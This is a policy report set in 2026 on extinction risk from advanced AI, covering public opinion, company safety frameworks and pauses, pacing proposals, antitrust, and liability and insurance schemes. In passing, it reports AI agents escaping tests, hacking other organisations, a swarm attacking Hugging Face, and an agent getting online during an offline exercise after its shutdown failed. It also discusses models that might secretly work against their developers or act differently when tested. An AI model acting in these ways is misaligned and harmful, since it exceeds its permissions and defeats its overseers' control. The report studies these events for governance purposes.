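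Public concern about AI was already high in 2025. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup asked 3,128 adults that spring to choose between two priorities, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

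The Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults shortly before releasing it. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% combines people who want a conditional halt with people who want a permanent ban, so it doesn't measure support for the law that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed. The institute also had an interest in the result, though the other polls make it plausible that a large majority favours caution.

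These questions measure different things. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs, cheating in schools or electricity bills. The Quinnipiac question does concern survival, but a person can be "somewhat concerned" about something she considers very unlikely, such as a plane crash. None of these figures measures how likely people think extinction is, or how much they would give up to reduce the risk.

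Opinion also differs between countries, which matters for any treaty. In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

### What people voted on

People answering a poll give up nothing by their answers and usually consider one subject at a time. In an election, voters have to weigh AI against prices, health care, immigration and their feelings about the parties. A large majority that is mildly worried about AI may therefore have less influence than a small minority that will vote against a candidate because of it. None of these polls measured the size of that minority.

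The clearest votes on anything connected with AI concerned data centres, which house the computers that train and run models. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict their construction. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents mainly complained about higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

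These votes are evidence that communities will resist AI companies when the harms are local, but poor evidence that people voted to prevent extinction. Similarly, the public anger that helped end atmospheric nuclear tests was mostly about fallout, not extinction. Local restrictions on data centres could slow AI a little by making computing power scarcer, but a company that loses a vote in one town can often build in another.

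### A resignation at Anthropic

Public criticism from inside the companies drew far more attention than the blockade had. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after a summer in which several developers reported that their AI agents had escaped from tests or broken into other organisations' computers. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

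*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Coxon's argument that researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making that decision alone. Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners as the race intensified. His warning was therefore mainly a prediction about incentives, and he had worked at the company for only four months.

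Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, so he gave up money to speak out. That doesn't make him right about the danger, but it makes his warning a poor fit for sceptics' long-held suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful.

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment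 for superintelligence". Common Dreams reports that Samuel Marks, who also works on safety there, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

If Hubinger's lower limit is taken literally, the expected deaths are

0.1 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,000.

For the American collider, Kent had objected to an upper limit on risk that implied 120 expected deaths. But Hubinger's percentage is a personal judgement, whereas physicists calculated the collider limit from cosmic-ray measurements. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about a future superintelligence (Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*), which many readers of the shorter quotations would have missed. His admission that there was no plan is more useful to a regulator than his percentage, because it describes his own team's work and an outsider could check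 it.

### What can be traced to the resignation

Coxon's posts clearly led to the attention and the colleagues' statements, and Hubinger was answering him directly. Little else can be confidently credited to Coxon, because so much had happened before he posted.

Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns the next day, but he had already announced his plan for a ban on superintelligence on 3 September, five days before the resignation. Dissent among staff also predated the resignation. By mid-August, more than 1,000 researchers at the leading AI companies had signed a letter warning that AI might advance beyond human control.

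Several company heads called for slower development within days of Coxon's resignation, but Amodei had already signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories wrote that society might need the option of buying time, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. In September Amodei said he had changed his mind over "the last few months", and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Executives have an obvious reason to deny that a junior employee shamed them into changing position, but the July statement is independent evidence that they were already moving in this direction.

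The resignation may still have affected the timing. A chief executive considering a difficult announcement has more reason to make it when 100 million people have just read that his company is gambling with their lives and his own staff agree. The resignation may also have made recruits harder to attract, or other researchers more willing to speak. Those effects would be the best evidence of reputational pressure, but companies have little reason to publish the private decisions that would reveal them.

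The polls cannot show how much Coxon influenced public opinion either. AP-NORC published its results a month after Coxon resigned, and by then Americans had also heard about the incidents with AI agents, the proposed ban and Florida's attempt to halt OpenAI's development. To isolate his influence, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people the same question just before and just after 8 September.

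## Superintelligent AI: how the companies respond

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI might kill everyone, and their companies keep building more powerful models. The companies usually argue that the danger depends on how carefully a company builds the technology, and that less careful companies would take the lead if they stopped. They cite their written safety rules as evidence of care. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused or delayed some of their training, though no court or legislature had ordered them to.

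### Rules the companies wrote for themselves

In a voluntary safety framework, a company sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions each would require. A capability threshold is the level at which an ability calls for new precautions. It tracks the danger more closely than a limit on computing power does, but it requires testing, which the company normally does itself.

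The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has reduced the risk enough. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical includes a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision, with no vote for anyone outside the company.

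A company can also rewrite its rules. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, provided OpenAI publicly discloses that it is doing so. Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its 2023 policy had ruled out training more powerful models until it had adequate safeguards. The new version dropped that promise and committed Anthropic to a delay only if it was leading the race and its leaders saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Both changes rest on the argument that a company holding back alone does not make the world safer. That may be true, but the changes make the rules weakest in a close race, when companies have the most reason to neglect safety.

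California penalizes companies for breaking their published plans, which should make their promises firmer. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy the state and kept a separate policy for its real decisions.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division, have published similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, all of these companies and the Chinese developer Zhipu also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks within limits they had set. No inspectors check whether the companies keep this promise, and there are no penalties for breaking it.

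### June and July 2026: requests to the government

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes laws on frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. The laws would cover any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator to read its unedited risk report and publish a review.

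A government agency could then fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. It could act if the company had not published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified, was biased or lacked time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic offers several ways to limit the agency's power, such as making it go through a court or barring it from acting on its own view of the risk. Under the second restriction, the agency would depend heavily on an evaluator the developer had chosen. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggests assigning evaluators at random when the stakes are high.

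The proposal would let the agency block a deployment but not a training run, and it placed no obligations on Anthropic in the meantime. It still went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the proposal, Amodei complained that legislatures moved too slowly for a technology that had learned within four years to write most of the code at major AI companies.

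In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thought this restraint, and how little the letter said about extinction, allowed people with very different views to sign (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

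Signatories of the nonbinding letter included Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and the head of its safety work, Anca Dragan. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much they disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted AI companies to design the tools before the government stepped in.

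### August: OpenAI reaches its own threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Its framework therefore required safeguards during development. The company slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

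OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold with no end date. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning in which a sufficiently capable model can use tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the activity it monitored.

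That is a lot to spend, if the figure is right, but nobody outside the company could check it. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) collected Chinese readers' doubts. Some called the pause marketing. Others suspected that "safety" could become a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders cannot tell a safety pause from a failed run. Altman had said that a new model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about a month after the warning. The threshold had changed how the company trained its models, as the framework intended, but it delayed Astra only briefly.

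### September: a plan, a second pause and an accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the whole internet.

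He thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
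3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. It promised the evaluators desks, badges and laptops, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). It set no limit on how fast it would develop AI, and Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

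Amodei's rivals agreed within hours. Altman promised to give evaluators the same access, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the plan, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Altman had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting that week.

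Governments were less receptive. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown and President Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". *ModelTalk*, from the podcast ChinaTalk, described the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank".

OpenAI paused again later that month. On 20 September one of its agents got onto the internet during an exercise that was supposed to be offline. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and all their use of tools. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the conditions for resuming, which were that the company confirm it had closed the gap and carry out further simulated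 attacks on the system. This pause was broader than the one in August and had a clear test for ending it, although OpenAI would decide when it had passed.

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the AI companies and presented a voluntary accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI division and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to monitor their systems' abilities and behaviour and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord signalled that no federal regulation would follow for now. It went further than anything else Meta and xAI had promised that autumn.

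### Letting evaluators in

The main candidates to check a company's promises are outside evaluators, most of them small non-profits. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found no agreement on who should pay them, how much they should see or whom they should report to. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

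OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

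These terms are useful, and OpenAI had no legal duty to grant them. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that they probably satisfy the September accord but fall short of Altman's promise of access like an employee's. Four months is also a short time to observe a company that trains models all year. Even complete access would give limited assurance, because a model may behave differently outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in any other setting.

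### November: a delay, and limits tied to capability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described on 30 November what he wanted in a law and what Anthropic was already doing, and the two differ a good deal.

| What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Publishes risk reports |
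| Compulsory tests and audits, with a regulator able to block training, internal use or release | Works with outside testers, but makes the decision itself |
| Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Gives evaluators access similar to an employee's |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors | A trial wait of 14 days |
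| Power to block models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Delayed its own next training run by at least six weeks |

The largest change from the June framework is that a regulator could now stop training as well as deployment. The waiting period is also new. It is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement by giving researchers time to study a new model before it helps build another. During the wait, the company could still use the model for safety work.

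Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It will postpone it again if its security and alignment work is not ready, but smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei, the CEO, as saying that no security incident prompted the delay. The company is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and related work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei called all these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop any of them without breaking a promise.

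In November, OpenAI leaders Jakub Pachocki, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed limits tied to measured capability. Altman and Brockman's proposal appeared a few hours after Amodei's essay. According to Diario TI, it relies on standards that the companies would agree among themselves and gives the government no specific role. Its main weakness is that a company that disliked the standards could decline to adopt them.

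Any such limit needs a measure that works for every company's models. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN to the N word fragments that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) ÷ N).

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a better one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same unseen text. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure. But predicting text well is not the same as being dangerous, since reinforcement learning or access to tools can make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity.

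Counting training operations has also become a less reliable way to measure capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent progress had come more from better methods than from extra computing power. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. On ModelTalk, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to a pause.

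### Why two companies may race when both would rather not

Companies often say that they cannot slow down alone. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives one company's payoff, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies would rather slow down together, which is worth 4 to each, than race together, which is worth 2 to each. Overtaking a cautious rival wins customers but raises the chance of disaster, so it is worth only 3. A company that slows down alone does worst, because it loses the market and still faces the danger.

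Let p be the probability, in the company's opinion, that its rival will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). The company should slow down only if

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

If each company is only 60% sure that the other will slow down, both will race, although neither wants to. Inspectors who could show each company what the other was doing might raise that confidence above two thirds, and both would then slow down without any threat of punishment. Coordination gets harder with more companies. If there are five rivals and each is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

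Now suppose that winning the race alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so trust is not enough. Inspection still helps if it leads to a response. Say that inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the rival to start racing too, which leaves the cheat with 2. Cheating is worth

5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d,

which is less than the 4 from keeping the agreement if d is above 1/3. Inspectors who missed half of all violations would be good enough, provided they caught the rest in time.

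The size of the prize therefore matters a great deal, and politicians keep describing it as enormous. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* discusses a more elaborate model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In that model, the belief that the winner takes everything reduces the room for agreement more than any other factor. If the country behind would race while the leader paused, greater fear of catastrophe makes it stop, but having fewer chips does not. If the model is right, Amodei's September essay was mistaken to put much more emphasis on restricting China's chips than on sharing evidence of danger with Beijing.

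Verification is also much easier to model mathematically than to carry out. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference inside American companies, but no Chinese developer has agreed to admit them.

### Competition law

American companies that agreed to slow AI development together might violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output for its own sake, as automatically illegal, whatever the motive. For others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to improve models more slowly could look like a restriction on output.

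A safety agreement among AI companies could violate antitrust law even if the companies meant well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, and the Court refused to accept public safety as a reason for suppressing competition. An AI company could reply that it was restricting a danger rather than a service, but few would want to risk triple damages to test that argument.

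Without an exemption, any company may slow down on its own or admit evaluators. Companies may also fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable, though existing law only partly protects such joint research. Amodei asked the government for a waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits, but firms with a waiver could use an agreement to slow down as a way to protect their lead. A statute that set the same limits for every company would largely avoid both this danger and the need for a waiver. Companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal, and the limits would also cover a firm that refused to sign.

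### Lobbying and campaign money

The companies have also tried to influence which laws they will face. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed barring states for years from enforcing their own AI laws, without replacing those laws with federal rules. Amodei publicly opposed the proposal, while OpenAI asked the White House to protect companies from the growing number of state laws. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1.

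Anthropic's position is harder to follow. In its June framework, the company accepted that Congress might override state laws, but only narrowly and only in exchange for strong federal rules. According to Diario TI, which cites the news site TechCrunch, a draft bill from Anthropic that emerged in October would have annulled state laws. By November Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and said that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that Anthropic's lobbyists aim for minimal oversight whatever its essays propose. The draft may have been an opening offer, but legislators will see the lobbyists' texts more often than the essays.

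The AI industry spends some of its money on elections. Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes state rules that it considers too strict, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has set up its own funds for state elections.

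OpenAI also asked the judge in the Musk trial to exclude the testimony of Stuart Russell, a prominent critic.

The next Congress may be more willing to regulate AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI safety bill. Trump, who has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", could still veto such a bill.

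### Publicity, self-interest or too little

Cynics explained the September essay by saying that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI, too, had raised $20 billion to expand while its owner endorsed a slower pace. A reputation for caution may well attract investors, staff and customers. Amodei says so himself, and he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, so that those companies will copy them. But if outsiders can tell whether a company keeps its promises, a good reputation gives it a reason to keep them as well as to make them.

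A more serious charge is that the companies want rules that suit them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Anthropic's proposals do not fit the simplest version of this argument, because they exempt small companies and would let a regulator stop Anthropic's own training. They better fit a subtler version, in which making every company slow down keeps the leading companies ahead.

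The strongest criticism is that the voluntary measures are too small. Diario TI reports that American companies are usually a few months apart and sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up between 12% and 23% of such a lead over China, so Anthropic could afford a longer one. The delay looks smaller still beside METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, though the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it does not, the remaining 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as

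46 × 2 = 92 weeks

at the earlier pace. Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November, the month in which it announced the delay. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would restrain a company determined to get round them. He expects that Meta or xAI could easily write a risk report that met the letter of the law.

Amodei calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The first reason is a good argument against stopping alone, but not against a halt that every developer joined and inspectors could check. The other two would apply even then, but they depend on his confidence that Anthropic can make a superintelligence safe, and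 Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for doing so. Mowshowitz has asked Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone took part.

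## Liability and insurance when no one would be left to sue

Liability law can make AI developers careful even where regulators know little, and companies cannot rewrite it as they can their own voluntary safety rules. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%, which prevents $2 million of expected harm. A firm that would have to pay for the accident has a financial reason to take the precaution, even if no official requires it.

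### The limit of a firm's assets

Liability gives a firm less incentive to take care once the possible harm exceeds what the firm owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. An electricity company with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

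Extinction is the extreme case. Suppose a project has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and value each life at $10 million. The expected harm is

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $8 trillion.

If the firm responsible is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only

0.0001 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $100 million.

The firm has a financial incentive to spend up to $100 million to remove a risk that costs humanity 80,000 times as much. Even $100 million overstates that incentive, since no court would be left to collect the money. The firm's owners and staff would also die, which is a good reason to be careful, but they would have that reason without liability law.

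Victims of a smaller disaster would have trouble proving negligence, which requires them to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. Shavell points out that a negligence rule can work better than one that makes firms pay regardless of fault, because even a poor firm will take proper care if doing so frees it from all liability. But a court has to know what proper care is, and nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Current American law also does not count declining to build a system as a reasonable precaution.

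### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes collecting the money before the catastrophe. A company would owe punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish or deter, when its AI caused a smaller accident that revealed a danger of something far worse. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might qualify. If it did, OpenAI would pay for the actual damage and a share of the expected harm from the larger danger.

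In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that frontier AI developers should pay for the harm their systems cause however careful they were, so victims would not have to prove negligence. This rule, called strict liability, already applies to especially dangerous activities such as blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger, to which Weil compares frontier AI. He would also require developers to buy insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models.

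The damages become enormous when applied to the trillion-dollar firm. If warning accidents are 100 times as likely as extinction, the chance of one is 1 in 100. For the firm to expect to pay the full $8 trillion, each accident would have to cost it

$8 trillion ÷ 0.01 = $800 trillion.

No firm could pay that. But the proposal would still make a difference, because an accident that cost the firm everything it owned would give it an expected loss of

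0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

That is 100 times the $100 million it stands to lose from extinction itself, though still only 1/800 of the expected harm.

If warning accidents were more common, the damages for each would be lower. For damages to fall to $1 trillion per accident, accidents would have to be 80,000 times as likely as extinction. With an extinction risk of one in 10,000, that means eight accidents on average, and the first would bankrupt the firm. With a risk of one in 10 million, it means less than a 1% chance of an accident. Punitive damages could therefore cover all of a very small extinction risk if warning accidents were common enough, but not a risk as large as one in 10,000.

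### Weil's answers and his critics

Compulsory insurance is the part of the plan that could stop a project before any accident. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that a company could train or release a model only after an insurer agreed to sell it an affordable policy. The insurer might be more cautious than a founder who doubts that AI is dangerous.

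Like the companies they cover, insurers cannot lose more than they own. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. All American property and casualty insurers together have around $1.1 trillion in spare capital. A law that required $800 trillion of cover would in effect ban the technology, because no company could buy that much. An insurer could sell cover against extinction for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay a claim.

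Weil accepts that his plan would work poorly if companies expected few warning accidents. He also recognises that a company might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore set higher damages where the cheapest ways of preventing the accident would also have reduced that risk. This gives companies the right incentive in theory, but a jury would have to estimate how a precaution against a hacking incident affects the chance of extinction.

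American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a disaster that did not happen. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. An accident that did $1 billion of damage would therefore rarely justify more than about $9 billion in punitive damages. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes, and a statute would also give companies advance notice.

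Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the damages would make companies safer, because a company might get more for its money from good lawyers than from safety research. He would have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the risk estimated by a survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, a method designed to reward honesty. To stop a company from lowering its own fee, the government could ignore that company's answers when setting it.

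The fee is effectively a tax, so it works even if no one would survive to collect damages, but its size depends on the survey's estimate of the risk. At the earlier valuation of human life, a one in a billion chance of extinction gives a fee of $80 million, which a large developer could pay. A 10% chance, the lower end of what Anthropic's Evan Hubinger estimates for the next decade, gives $8,000 trillion. No developer could pay that, so by setting the fee the government would be deciding whether to permit the project, and that decision would be only as reliable as the estimate.

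*Extinction Bounties*, an anonymous website, suggests fining dangerous conduct instead. It adapts an idea of the economist Robin Hanson, in which people carry insurance to pay their fines and whoever exposes an offence receives a reward. Fines could be imposed before any accident, but legislators would still have to define the offence.

Other lawyers object to giving liability such a central role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. His reply holds for harm a company can pay for, but the gap-filler view fits extinction better, because the company would never have to pay for the largest part of the risk.

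Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raised their insurance costs by more than the extra safety was worth. This is a serious objection to applying strict liability to every small injury, but it matters much less for a danger to everyone's life, which nobody can usefully insure against.

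### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has combined liability with compulsory insurance for nuclear power, a potentially catastrophic technology, since 1957. Electricity companies were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the companies owe after an accident. In return, a plant's owner takes on all liability for nuclear damage to the public and gives up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

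The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the money would be raised:

1. Private insurance pays the first $500 million for each site.
2. If that runs out, the owners of all the large reactors share the remaining cost, up to about $158 million per reactor.
3. A surcharge of 5% can raise each reactor's share to $165.9 million.

The pool contains 95 reactors, so the cap is

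$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors. The pool also includes a reactor at San Onofre, California, that no longer operates, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If damage exceeds the liability cap, Congress decides whether to provide more. No accident has used up the private insurance. The worst, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal fees.

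*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that nuclear insurance makes operators safer. Private insurers send specialist engineers to inspect plants and charge more where the engineers find problems. They have also judged the danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data showed that the insurers were closer.

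Nuclear plant owners also jointly own an insurer, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants too. After one company ignored its warnings, the institute repeated them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. Plant owners have a financial reason to support such pressure, since each could owe $165.9 million for an accident at another owner's plant.

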